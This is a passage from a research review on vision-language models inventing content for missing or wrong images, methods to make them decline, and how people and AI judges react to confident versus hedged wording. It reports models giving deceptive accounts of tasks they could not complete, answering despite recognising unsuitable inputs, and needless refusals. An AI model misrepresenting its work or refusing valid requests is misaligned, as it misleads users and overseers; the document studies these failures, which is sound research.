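This is odd, because the model had lost no information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but when left to assume an image, it makes up one that would fit, drawing on patterns in how people write benchmark questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports this explanation.

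The added text also asked for a reason and directed the model to its own knowledge, and either could be a simpler explanation for the change in its answers. The comparison also covers only one model. Still, the evidence was missing in both conditions, so the switch between describing an image and openly guessing came from the prompt's assumptions. Confident wording in these cases seems to depend on the kind of reply the question calls for, without any check that the evidence is there.

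### How a model fills in an image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. The usual training examples always include the right image, so nothing in the training objective depends on what the model does without one. They propose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that the question makes likely:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv \;\approx\; p(a \mid q, v^{\star})$$

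Here *a* is the answer, *q* is the question, *v* is an image and ∅ is the absence of one. The term *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the model's estimate of how likely each image is given the question, and *v*\* is the most likely image. If people mostly collect medical images that show something wrong, the most likely image will show disease, which would explain the skew in Gemini's diagnoses.

The two sides of the approximation imply very different levels of confidence. Suppose a thousand invoices with different totals are equally likely. Averaging over them gives each total a probability of 0.1%, which is appropriately uncertain. Replacing the average with a single invoice gives that invoice's total a probability near 100%. Ahmed and colleagues assume this replacement rather than derive it, and Gemini's varied diagnoses fit the average at least as well. Even if a model spreads its probability over many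 totals, its reply can still state one of them without hedging.

They also show that ignoring images costs a model little when the text gives the answer away. The extra training loss equals the information that the image adds once the question is known:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

If the answer to a type of yes/no question about images is "yes" 95% of the time, a model that ignores the image loses at most 0.29 bits of information per question, compared with 1 bit when the answers split evenly. This helps explain how models get high benchmark scores without images, but not why a model would invent a number plate, because the question contains no clue to the number.

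*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that models answer questions about missing images in two ways. A model may answer from habits of language, or it may form an internal representation of a false image and answer from that. The researchers collected responses that models gave with an image present, and labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. Probes could partly recover these labels from the activations of two open models, and did best on radiology questions whose text gave few clues to the answer. The label is only a proxy, since a model that uses the image can still give the same response if the image confirms what the text suggested. If the hypothesis is right, removing clues from the text of training questions would reduce only the mirages that come from language habits.

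### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI had already trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, against this failure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document released with the model, describes giving it tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarding it for admitting so. Some were coding tasks that were too large, for example, or that needed network or hardware access the model lacked. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. In a third group, it removed important content from the user's request, such as the image that a question was about.

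OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that OpenAI's grading classified as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about scientific charts, images removed | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| AbstentionBench: share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

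The large improvements are all on tests that resemble the training. The improvement is much smaller on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built from many kinds of unanswerable question. gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain on nearly half of those questions. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. None of the four measures penalizes needless refusals, so a model that declined every request would score perfectly on all of them.

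### Two pictures of GPT-5

The 9% rate seems hard to reconcile with the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found, since GPT-5 was among the models they tested. A difference in model version probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because developers who call GPT-5 through OpenAI's API get the thinking model, although the researchers also ran some GPT models with reasoning switched off. But the 60% figure is an average, and GPT-5's own rate could differ from it.

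The scoring differs more. Asadi and colleagues counted every reply as a mirage unless it showed doubt. OpenAI counted only replies classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. If the model's private reasoning also treated the missing chart as present, a reply that matched the reasoning might not count as deceptive. But o3's rate of 87% suggests that OpenAI counted most invented answers, so scoring is probably not the main reason the results differ.

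The questions also differ. OpenAI removed the images from one set of chart questions, after training the model on requests with missing content. Phantom-0 covers 20 subjects, and some of its questions end with "Answer based on the image," which pushes the model towards an answer. GPT-5 may well have learned to report a missing chart but still describe a missing chest X-ray. In one of the published examples, it wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and said there was no abnormality.

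### Newer models

Anthropic now tests for the same failure, which it calls "input hallucinations", and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives them their own section. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, they include inventing the content of missing inputs and claiming to have tools that nobody provided. In a related test, on questions with false premises of any kind, Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's November 2026 card for its newest models also covers impossible tasks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

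A comparison across companies comes from Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*. They gave 14 models questions with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, or a plain black one. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which had the right image, so their rates cannot exceed 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images on which the model went ahead:

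| Model | Plain question | Also asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 79% |

With a plain question, these rates are no better than those of Asadi and colleagues. But they overstate the problem because the judge could count a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. It was given only the text of the reply and checked only for uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues compared two ways of scoring smaller open models on a similar test. The models' mirage rates were 70% to 98% with a judge given only the reply, and 45% to 88% with one also told what the image showed.

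The second column shows results when models were prompted for a label (related, unrelated or blank) as well as an answer. Its rates count wrong labels instead of confident replies, so some of the drop comes from the change in scoring. Even so, the leading models could usually recognize an unsuitable image when prompted for a label, though the smaller Llama model usually could not.

### Are the models playing along?

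These questions may invite the model to pretend. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies both an X-ray and a fracture, and a cooperative reader might imagine both. Several results come from prompts with stronger cues. In the diagnosis test, Gemini was told that an image was attached. Most of the benchmark prompts required exactly one answer, which left no room to report that the image was missing. In the companies' own chat products, models pointed out the missing image more often, until Asadi and colleagues added a line falsely stating that there was one attachment. The leading models can usually identify an unsuitable image when asked, so an inability to detect such images does not explain most of their confident replies.

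The objection explains less of the basic result. Phantom-0 used bare questions with no false attachment count, and nothing in them suggests fiction. If a model had said it was making an assumption, its reply would not have counted as a mirage. OpenAI's chart questions presuppose an image just as firmly, yet gpt-5-thinking seldom answered as if it had one. A clerk whose upload failed would send the same words as someone who wanted a made-up total, and the clerk could not tell from the reply which request the model had answered.

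If strong models recognise that an image is unsuitable but answer anyway, the remedy is to prompt or train them to check that the image is suitable before answering. Models that cannot recognise an unsuitable image need better perception or a separate detector.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues include questions with missing or wrong images in training. Their method, TIDE, first trains the link between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its correct image out of five candidates. It then fine-tunes the language model on 3,000 questions, each of which appears four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it has the correct image and to decline otherwise.

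They applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of image. The mirage rate on unsuitable images fell in every run, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages: black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages: wrong image, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
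| Mirages: wrong image, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusals: correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method nearly eliminates mirages on black images but helps much less with plausible images that are wrong, such as another patient's X-ray or another supplier's invoice. If 10 of 1,000 invoices came with another supplier's scan, training at these rates would help the model catch about one more of the ten, but would also make it refuse about 120 more of the legible, correctly matched invoices. If the ten scans were black instead, training would help it catch about seven more, with the same number of extra refusals.

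The harm to performance on valid images also varies between runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, cut mirages to 3%, but the model refused 44% of valid images and its accuracy on them fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can reduce needless refusals afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one version of Qwen, this cut them from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

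Telling the untrained Qwen model to abstain when necessary did nearly as well, with a mirage rate of 7%, but the model also refused to answer for 38% of valid images. Having it first judge whether the image supported the question almost eliminated mirages but raised needless refusals to 71%. Training also made the model harder to push into answering. An instruction to answer directly doubled the untrained model's mirage rate, from 45% to 90%, but raised the trained model's only from 14% to 16%.

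Further experiments with Qwen show how narrowly such training can work. Fine-tuning only on questions with the right image raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding black images to the training data taught the model to decline on those, but it still produced mirages on 92% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. A model that learns to admit one kind of missing evidence may therefore not admit another, so OpenAI's results may not hold beyond the situations it trained on.

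The judge in these tests agreed only moderately with human raters and tended to overcount mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. The tests also used black images to represent missing evidence, and a model might respond differently when it receives no image.

### Checking the image before releasing an answer

If a file is missing altogether, ordinary software can count the attachments before it calls the model. Wrong images are harder to catch. Miah and colleagues built a detector that decides whether to release an answer at all. It uses CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a common space, where related items lie close together. The detector compares the question with small patches of the image at each layer of CLIP's image encoder. It expects the best-matching patches to move closer to the question in later layers if the image is relevant, and combines four measurements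 into a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,s_{\text{final}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{late}} - s_{\text{early}}) + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

Here *s*<sub>final</sub> is the similarity between the question and the whole image, and *s*<sub>early</sub> and *s*<sub>late</sub> are the average similarities of the ten best patches in the early and late layers. The slope is the trend in these averages across all layers. If the score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

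This let through about 10% of unsuitable images. Adding other signals, including the model's own label for the image, reduced the share to between 8% and 10%. The checks took about 0.17 seconds, while the model's answer took 2.7 seconds. The comparison across layers may be unnecessary, because the plain similarity score from a newer encoder, SigLIP, separated suitable from unsuitable images better (an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.88).

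The detector also rejects many valid questions. It correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank. Of the 16.5% it misclassified, 7.5 percentage points were unsuitable images that it accepted. Since it rarely missed a blank image, most of the other 9 points must be suitable images that it rejected. Suitable images made up a quarter of the test, so it may have rejected up to 36% of them.

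Repeated sampling, which helped expose errors caused by typos, worked poorly here. With 11 answers per question, disagreement among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's samples had an AUROC of only 0.61 for detecting a wrong image. The samples can agree because the question's wording suggests an answer, or disagree because a correct image is hard to read.

The detector has the same weakness as TIDE. On one set of chest X-ray questions, its score distinguished the right patient's X-ray from another patient's no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Both images show a chest, and a question such as "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" fits either equally well. To catch the mix-up, the software needs information from outside the image, such as a patient's name or an invoice number, that it can match against the request.

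## How people interpret and act on confident wording

A model's hedging helps an overseer only if the overseer understands how much doubt it conveys and acts accordingly. People disagree widely about what words such as "likely" mean, and they tend to believe a confident source over a hesitant one. In experiments with AI systems, hedges make readers more careful, but readers still accept many wrong answers.

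### What "likely" means to different readers

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the Central Intelligence Agency analyst Sherman Kent recalled that a senior State Department official asked him a few days after the estimate what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had taken it to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

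Kent proposed tying a few phrases to fixed ranges:

| Phrase | Intended probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it with words like "serious". Some colleagues objected that his scale gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to get the agency to adopt it. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence readers broadly agreed about "probable" but disagreed about many other expressions.

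Later research found the same spread outside intelligence work. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person usually interprets a word consistently, but interpretations vary widely from person to person. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled 24 studies of medical wording. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 84% and "rare" to mean 10%, but answers varied a lot within and between studies.

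Publishing a scale that defines probability terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a range of probabilities to each term. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes the results. Readers' numbers often fell outside the official ranges, and showing them the conversion table helped only slightly. Some readers put the terms in a different order from the panel's. Readers also took high probabilities as lower than the panel meant and low ones as higher.

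How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A forecaster may reasonably call even a 10% chance of an avalanche high, because avalanches are usually much rarer than that.

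How a clerk interprets "likely" could decide whether a payment goes out. Suppose two clerks have the same information, and both approve any total they think has at least a 75% chance of being right. If the model writes "The total is likely $1,480," a clerk who reads "likely" as 80% pays, and one who reads it as 65% opens the scan to check.

### How language models read the same words

Language models rank these phrases in the same order as people do, but don't always assign them the same numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each of eleven phrases from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models' numbers were almost the same as people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher for most of the other phrases.

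The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to zero and the other as close to 50. The models' average matches the second group. A user from the first group could read "It is possible that the digit is a 3" as a remote chance when the model uses it for even odds.

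People also don't treat positive and negative phrases as exact opposites. If they did, the probabilities they assign to "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100%, but they add up to 85%, compared with about 96% for models. According to Petridis and colleagues, *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), a study of 924 people, also found that negative phrases have less precise meanings than positive ones.

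In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models use confidence phrases in their own answers, which asking a model what a phrase means doesn't show. They gave each of 115 phrases a confidence value based on human ratings, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, and told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include such phrases in their answers. They then replaced each phrase with its value and checked whether right answers received higher values than wrong ones. The values separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics.

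So a user who takes a model's words in their ordinary sense usually learns something but is occasionally misled. But the prompt gave the models a list of phrases, and their unprompted hedges may be less informative. The result also fits Liu and Cohan's finding that the same hedge accompanies different levels of intrinsic confidence on different sets of questions.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

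Even readers who agree about what a phrase means may give it too much weight. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In experiments by Price and Stone (2004), people compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser with the more extreme estimates, and thought that adviser knew more.

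Trusting confident wording is reasonable when confident speakers are more likely to be right, which often isn't true of language models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, stated near-maximum confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so someone who trusts its confident answers will be badly misled.

People can correct for overconfidence if they find out about the errors. Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked mock jurors to judge witnesses, and the jurors at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When they learned that both had been wrong about a detail, they favoured the witness who had been unsure of it. They saw that witness's uncertainty as a sign of good judgment and doubted the rest of the confident witness's testimony.

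This correction requires the listener to learn what really happened and remember how sure the speaker was. A clerk may do neither, because an overpaid supplier might not complain, and by the time anyone notices the error, the clerk has probably forgotten whether the model hedged.

### Confidence labels before and after the truth comes out

Warren and colleagues tested both stages by showing each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of an AI chatbot replying to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the replies were wrong, such as one that told the user to water the plant every day. Some participants saw no indicator of reliability and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a sentence in the reply. The researchers assigned the confidence level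 regardless of whether the reply was right, to isolate the effect of the signal.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong replies was almost identical (3.77 and 3.62). The confidence label, which carried no information, therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was right. Both effects were small, and people rated even low-confidence replies well above the midpoint.

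After the participants learned whether the reply was right, they rated their trust again, and the differences between the kinds of indicator disappeared. Correctness now had a large effect on trust, which rose by an average of 0.45 points for right replies and fell by an average of 1.42 for wrong ones.

That result is about the format of the indicator, and doesn't by itself show that the level of confidence stopped mattering. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The difference of about 0.15 is the same size as the initial gap in perceived accuracy. If the initial gap in trust was similar, people ended up trusting the confident and cautious chatbots about equally, which is a weaker correction than Tenney's jurors made.

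The experiment is a limited guide to real use. People rated a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so the results measure opinions, not reliance. Some of the hedges were also odd, such as the low-confidence physics reply's warning that there might be "disagreement in the math world" about a formula from introductory mechanics. The researchers also gave people the right answer immediately, which chatbot users can seldom count on.

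### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how people respond to hedged answers. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the replies they saw were right and four were wrong. Everyone could search the web, and those who saw replies could also follow the links in them.

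One group saw the replies without hedges. In two other groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, chosen at random. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The rest of the reply was identical. This is a clean test of wording, because nothing else differed. The table shows the estimated share of questions that people answered correctly:

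| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse than people without AI on questions the AI got wrong. They did about as well overall only because the AI helped them on the questions it got right.

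Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person hedges had more effect than impersonal ones because they are more engaging. Another possibility, based on their figures for individual replies, is that seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions made people warier of the AI on all of them. People who never saw a hedge overcame 33% of wrong replies. The impersonal group also overcame 33% of wrong replies when they were unhedged, and 48% when they were hedged, so the hedge affected only the reply it was attached to. The first-person group overcame 52% of hedged errors but also 44% of unhedged ones.

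This would also explain why only the first-person group became less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges). The comparison is exploratory, and the estimates are imprecise because each person answered only eight questions. But if it holds up, part of the benefit of first-person hedges comes from general distrust rather than a better sense of which answers to check.

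Hedges did prompt some checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. Small changes in wording can also affect reliance. In the capital-cities test by Zhou and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would rely on an answer that began "I'm pretty certain it's", but only 52% said they would rely on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's". The test had just 25 participants, so the difference is seven people, which is at most a reason to test a phrase before building it into a product.

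### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. A better system would hedge when the model is less confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues estimated how much that would help. They showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

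When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also more confident in the answers than the models' accuracy warranted.

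In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. People believed the answers more with each step up in stated certainty, and more when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help people spot errors (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

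Only the versions without an explanation isolate the effect of the wording, because in the others the instruction to sound unsure also changed the argument. In a physics question about two carts that stick together, the long "not sure" explanation wrongly suggested that the carts might move in different directions. A reader who lowered their estimate might have been responding to that suggestion and not to the words "not sure".

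To match wording to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues used two cut-offs, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, on the model's token probability *p*:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

They tested this rule by reanalyzing the second experiment, keeping only the estimates where the person had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. These estimates were better calibrated than those made with ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. The result is plausible, but it is a simulation. No participant had used a system whose hedges were consistently informative, and people who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or stop noticing them.

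Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered each question themselves, but they were no more accurate on the questions where the wording matched the model's confidence. They followed the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Kim and colleagues' result probably differs from Steyvers and colleagues' because participants in the medical study could check answers they doubted. They could search the web, and many did. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to rely on their own knowledge, and they mostly didn't know the subjects. Similarly, a clerk who can't open the scan or phone the supplier can do little with a hedge about a smudged total.

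### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

AI advice can make people much less willing to decline to answer a question, which is sometimes the right response when the advice is doubtful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so that following it would not be a sensible shortcut.

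In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it 3%. The third also asked people to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it, though the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

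Low confidence from people who said they didn't know can explain only a little of the confidence gap. In this experiment, people without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time. Even if they had reported zero confidence each time they declined, their average confidence on the remaining questions would have been about 36.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder with every question. People with access to the AI then asked for its advice less often and got more answers right (16%, up from 11%). They also declined to answer more often (8%, up from 2%), but still far less often than people without AI under the same rule (41%). In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

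Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people could get an answer, but not how sure it sounded, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from confident wording and how much from having something to write down. Showing some participants the same wrong answers with "I'm not sure, but" in front would separate the two. The results also don't show what happens when advice is usually right, in which case answering more often could be an improvement. Several newer models got most of these film questions right.

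### Does assertive wording persuade?

The evidence suggests that when an AI system tries to change someone's opinion, its success depends more on how much information it gives than on how sure it sounds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.

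Several results suggest that the AI's persuasiveness came from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from around 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

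The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did. Adjusting for both left its advantage unchanged, so they do not explain why it won. An earlier study, by contrast, found that words such as "completely" accounted for part of a model's advantage over people who were paid to persuade.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support the emphasis on information. One found that including more facts increased persuasion more than personalizing the message or using a larger model. The other found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

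None of this rules out an effect of confident wording, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign it at random. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages also changed how many claims it made. Their measure of wording is incomplete too, because a message with few strengtheners and few hedges consists mostly of flat assertions, which readers take as confident. A count of checkable claims may therefore partly be a count of confident statements. An experiment could separate the two only by giving some people hedged claims and others the same claims unhedged.

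In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, which used factual questions rather than opinions, confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's belief in the answers. Wording probably matters most when readers have little else to go on, as in a one-line answer, and less in a 14-minute conversation full of arguments. For a clerk checking a total that a model has read, a long explanation of how the model read it could be as misleading as the word "definitely".

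In the persuasion experiments, people also had no good way to discover that a claim was false. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), so they could not correct for overconfidence as Tenney's jurors did. The AI's effect did fade, though, from 13 points to 2 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

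### Can a model hedge too much?

Developers sometimes worry that people will learn to ignore a model that hedges constantly, even when it is right. Kent similarly warned that too many trivial "possibles" would make readers less alert to the ones that mattered.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI hedged right and wrong answers alike, so readers couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong. The results give a rough estimate of how much such hedges help and harm accuracy. With the first-person hedge, people were 8.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong (52.0% against 43.6% without the hedge) and 3.7 points less accurate when it was right (89.2% against 92.9%). The impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when it was right.

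Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *p*, the net change in readers' accuracy from hedging an answer is:

$$\text{net change} = (1-p) \times \text{gain} - p \times \text{loss}$$

In the experiment, *p* was 0.5, and both kinds of hedge helped. The net change reaches zero when *p* is about 0.69 for the first-person hedge and 0.57 for the impersonal one. Above those levels, indiscriminate hedging does more harm than good. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right:

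| Which answers have hedges | Extra errors avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, first person | 8 | 33 |
| All 1,000, impersonal | 15 | 105 |
| Only the 100 wrong ones, first person | 8 | 0 |
| Only the 100 wrong ones, impersonal | 15 | 0 |

These figures depend on people reacting to each hedge as they did in the experiment, where half the replies had one. If every reply had a hedge, people might well take less notice, which would reduce both the gains and the losses. An eight-question experiment can't show that kind of fatigue. The figures also depend on people being able to look things up, so that someone who doubts a right answer can confirm it.

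Still, the worry is justified for a model that is usually right and hedges everything, but it is a poor argument against hedging only the doubtful answers. No model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so real hedging will fall between the two cases in the table.

Vague doubt can also lower people's trust in true claims. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people rated their trust in news headlines before and after a chatbot checked them. When the chatbot called a headline unverifiable, trust generally fell whether the headline was true or false. The effect was not always statistically significant, and its size and direction varied between the paper's two studies. Trust likely fell because "unverifiable" gave readers a reason to doubt the headline but no way to resolve that doubt.

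How readers explain a hedge may also affect how they act on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to find or understand an answer, which is a good reason to check. A few thought it was protecting itself from liability or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who sees the same disclaimer on every reply could easily reach that second conclusion and stop reading it. A specific hedge, such as "One digit is smudged, so the total is either $1,430 or $1,480", is harder to dismiss as boilerplate, and the clerk who reads it knows what to look for on the scan.

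## How AI judges respond to confident wording

A company with thousands of invoices might have a second model check the first model's readings instead of a clerk. An AI judge like this can grade one answer at a time, as right or wrong or on a scale from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers. Developers also use these verdicts to rank models and choose training examples. A judge that is influenced by how sure an answer sounds could therefore approve wrong totals and make a model that expresses doubt look worse than one that never does.

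### Testing a judge for wording bias

To test for this, researchers hold the content of an answer fixed and change only its epistemic markers. Suppose the smudged digit really is an 8, and the judge receives the question, the correct total as a reference, and one of these answers:

- "The total is $1,480."
- "The total is definitely $1,480."
- "I'm not sure, but the total is $1,480."

All three versions give the right total, so a judge that grades only correctness should accept them all. If it accepts the plain version and rejects the hedged one, the hedge changed its verdict. For a judge that chooses between two answers, the test adds a wrong answer, "The total is $1,430," and varies the wording of both.

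Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, measure how often this happens with the verdict switch rate:

$$\text{verdict switch rate} = s_{\text{spoiled}} + s_{\text{fixed}}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = s_{\text{fixed}} - s_{\text{spoiled}}$$

Here *s*<sub>spoiled</sub> is the share of verdicts that go from correct to incorrect when the markers appear, and *s*<sub>fixed</sub> is the share that go from incorrect to correct. If hedges spoil eight verdicts out of 100 and fix three, the switch rate is 11% and accuracy falls by 5 points. Both numbers matter because switches in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy figure. When both answers in a pair had hedges, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, changed 22% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

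### Judges preferred plain answers

Lee and colleagues used 2,000 answers to factual questions, which the judge graded singly with a reference answer in view, and 823 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which it compared without a reference. GPT-4o inserted the strengtheners and hedges that language models use most often, and people checked the results. The judges saw each pair in both orders, since they often favour an answer for its position. The table shows how often they chose the right answer:

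| Judge | Both plain | Right answer strengthened | Right answer hedged | Right answer hedged, wrong one strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 67% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 83% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 88% | 90% |

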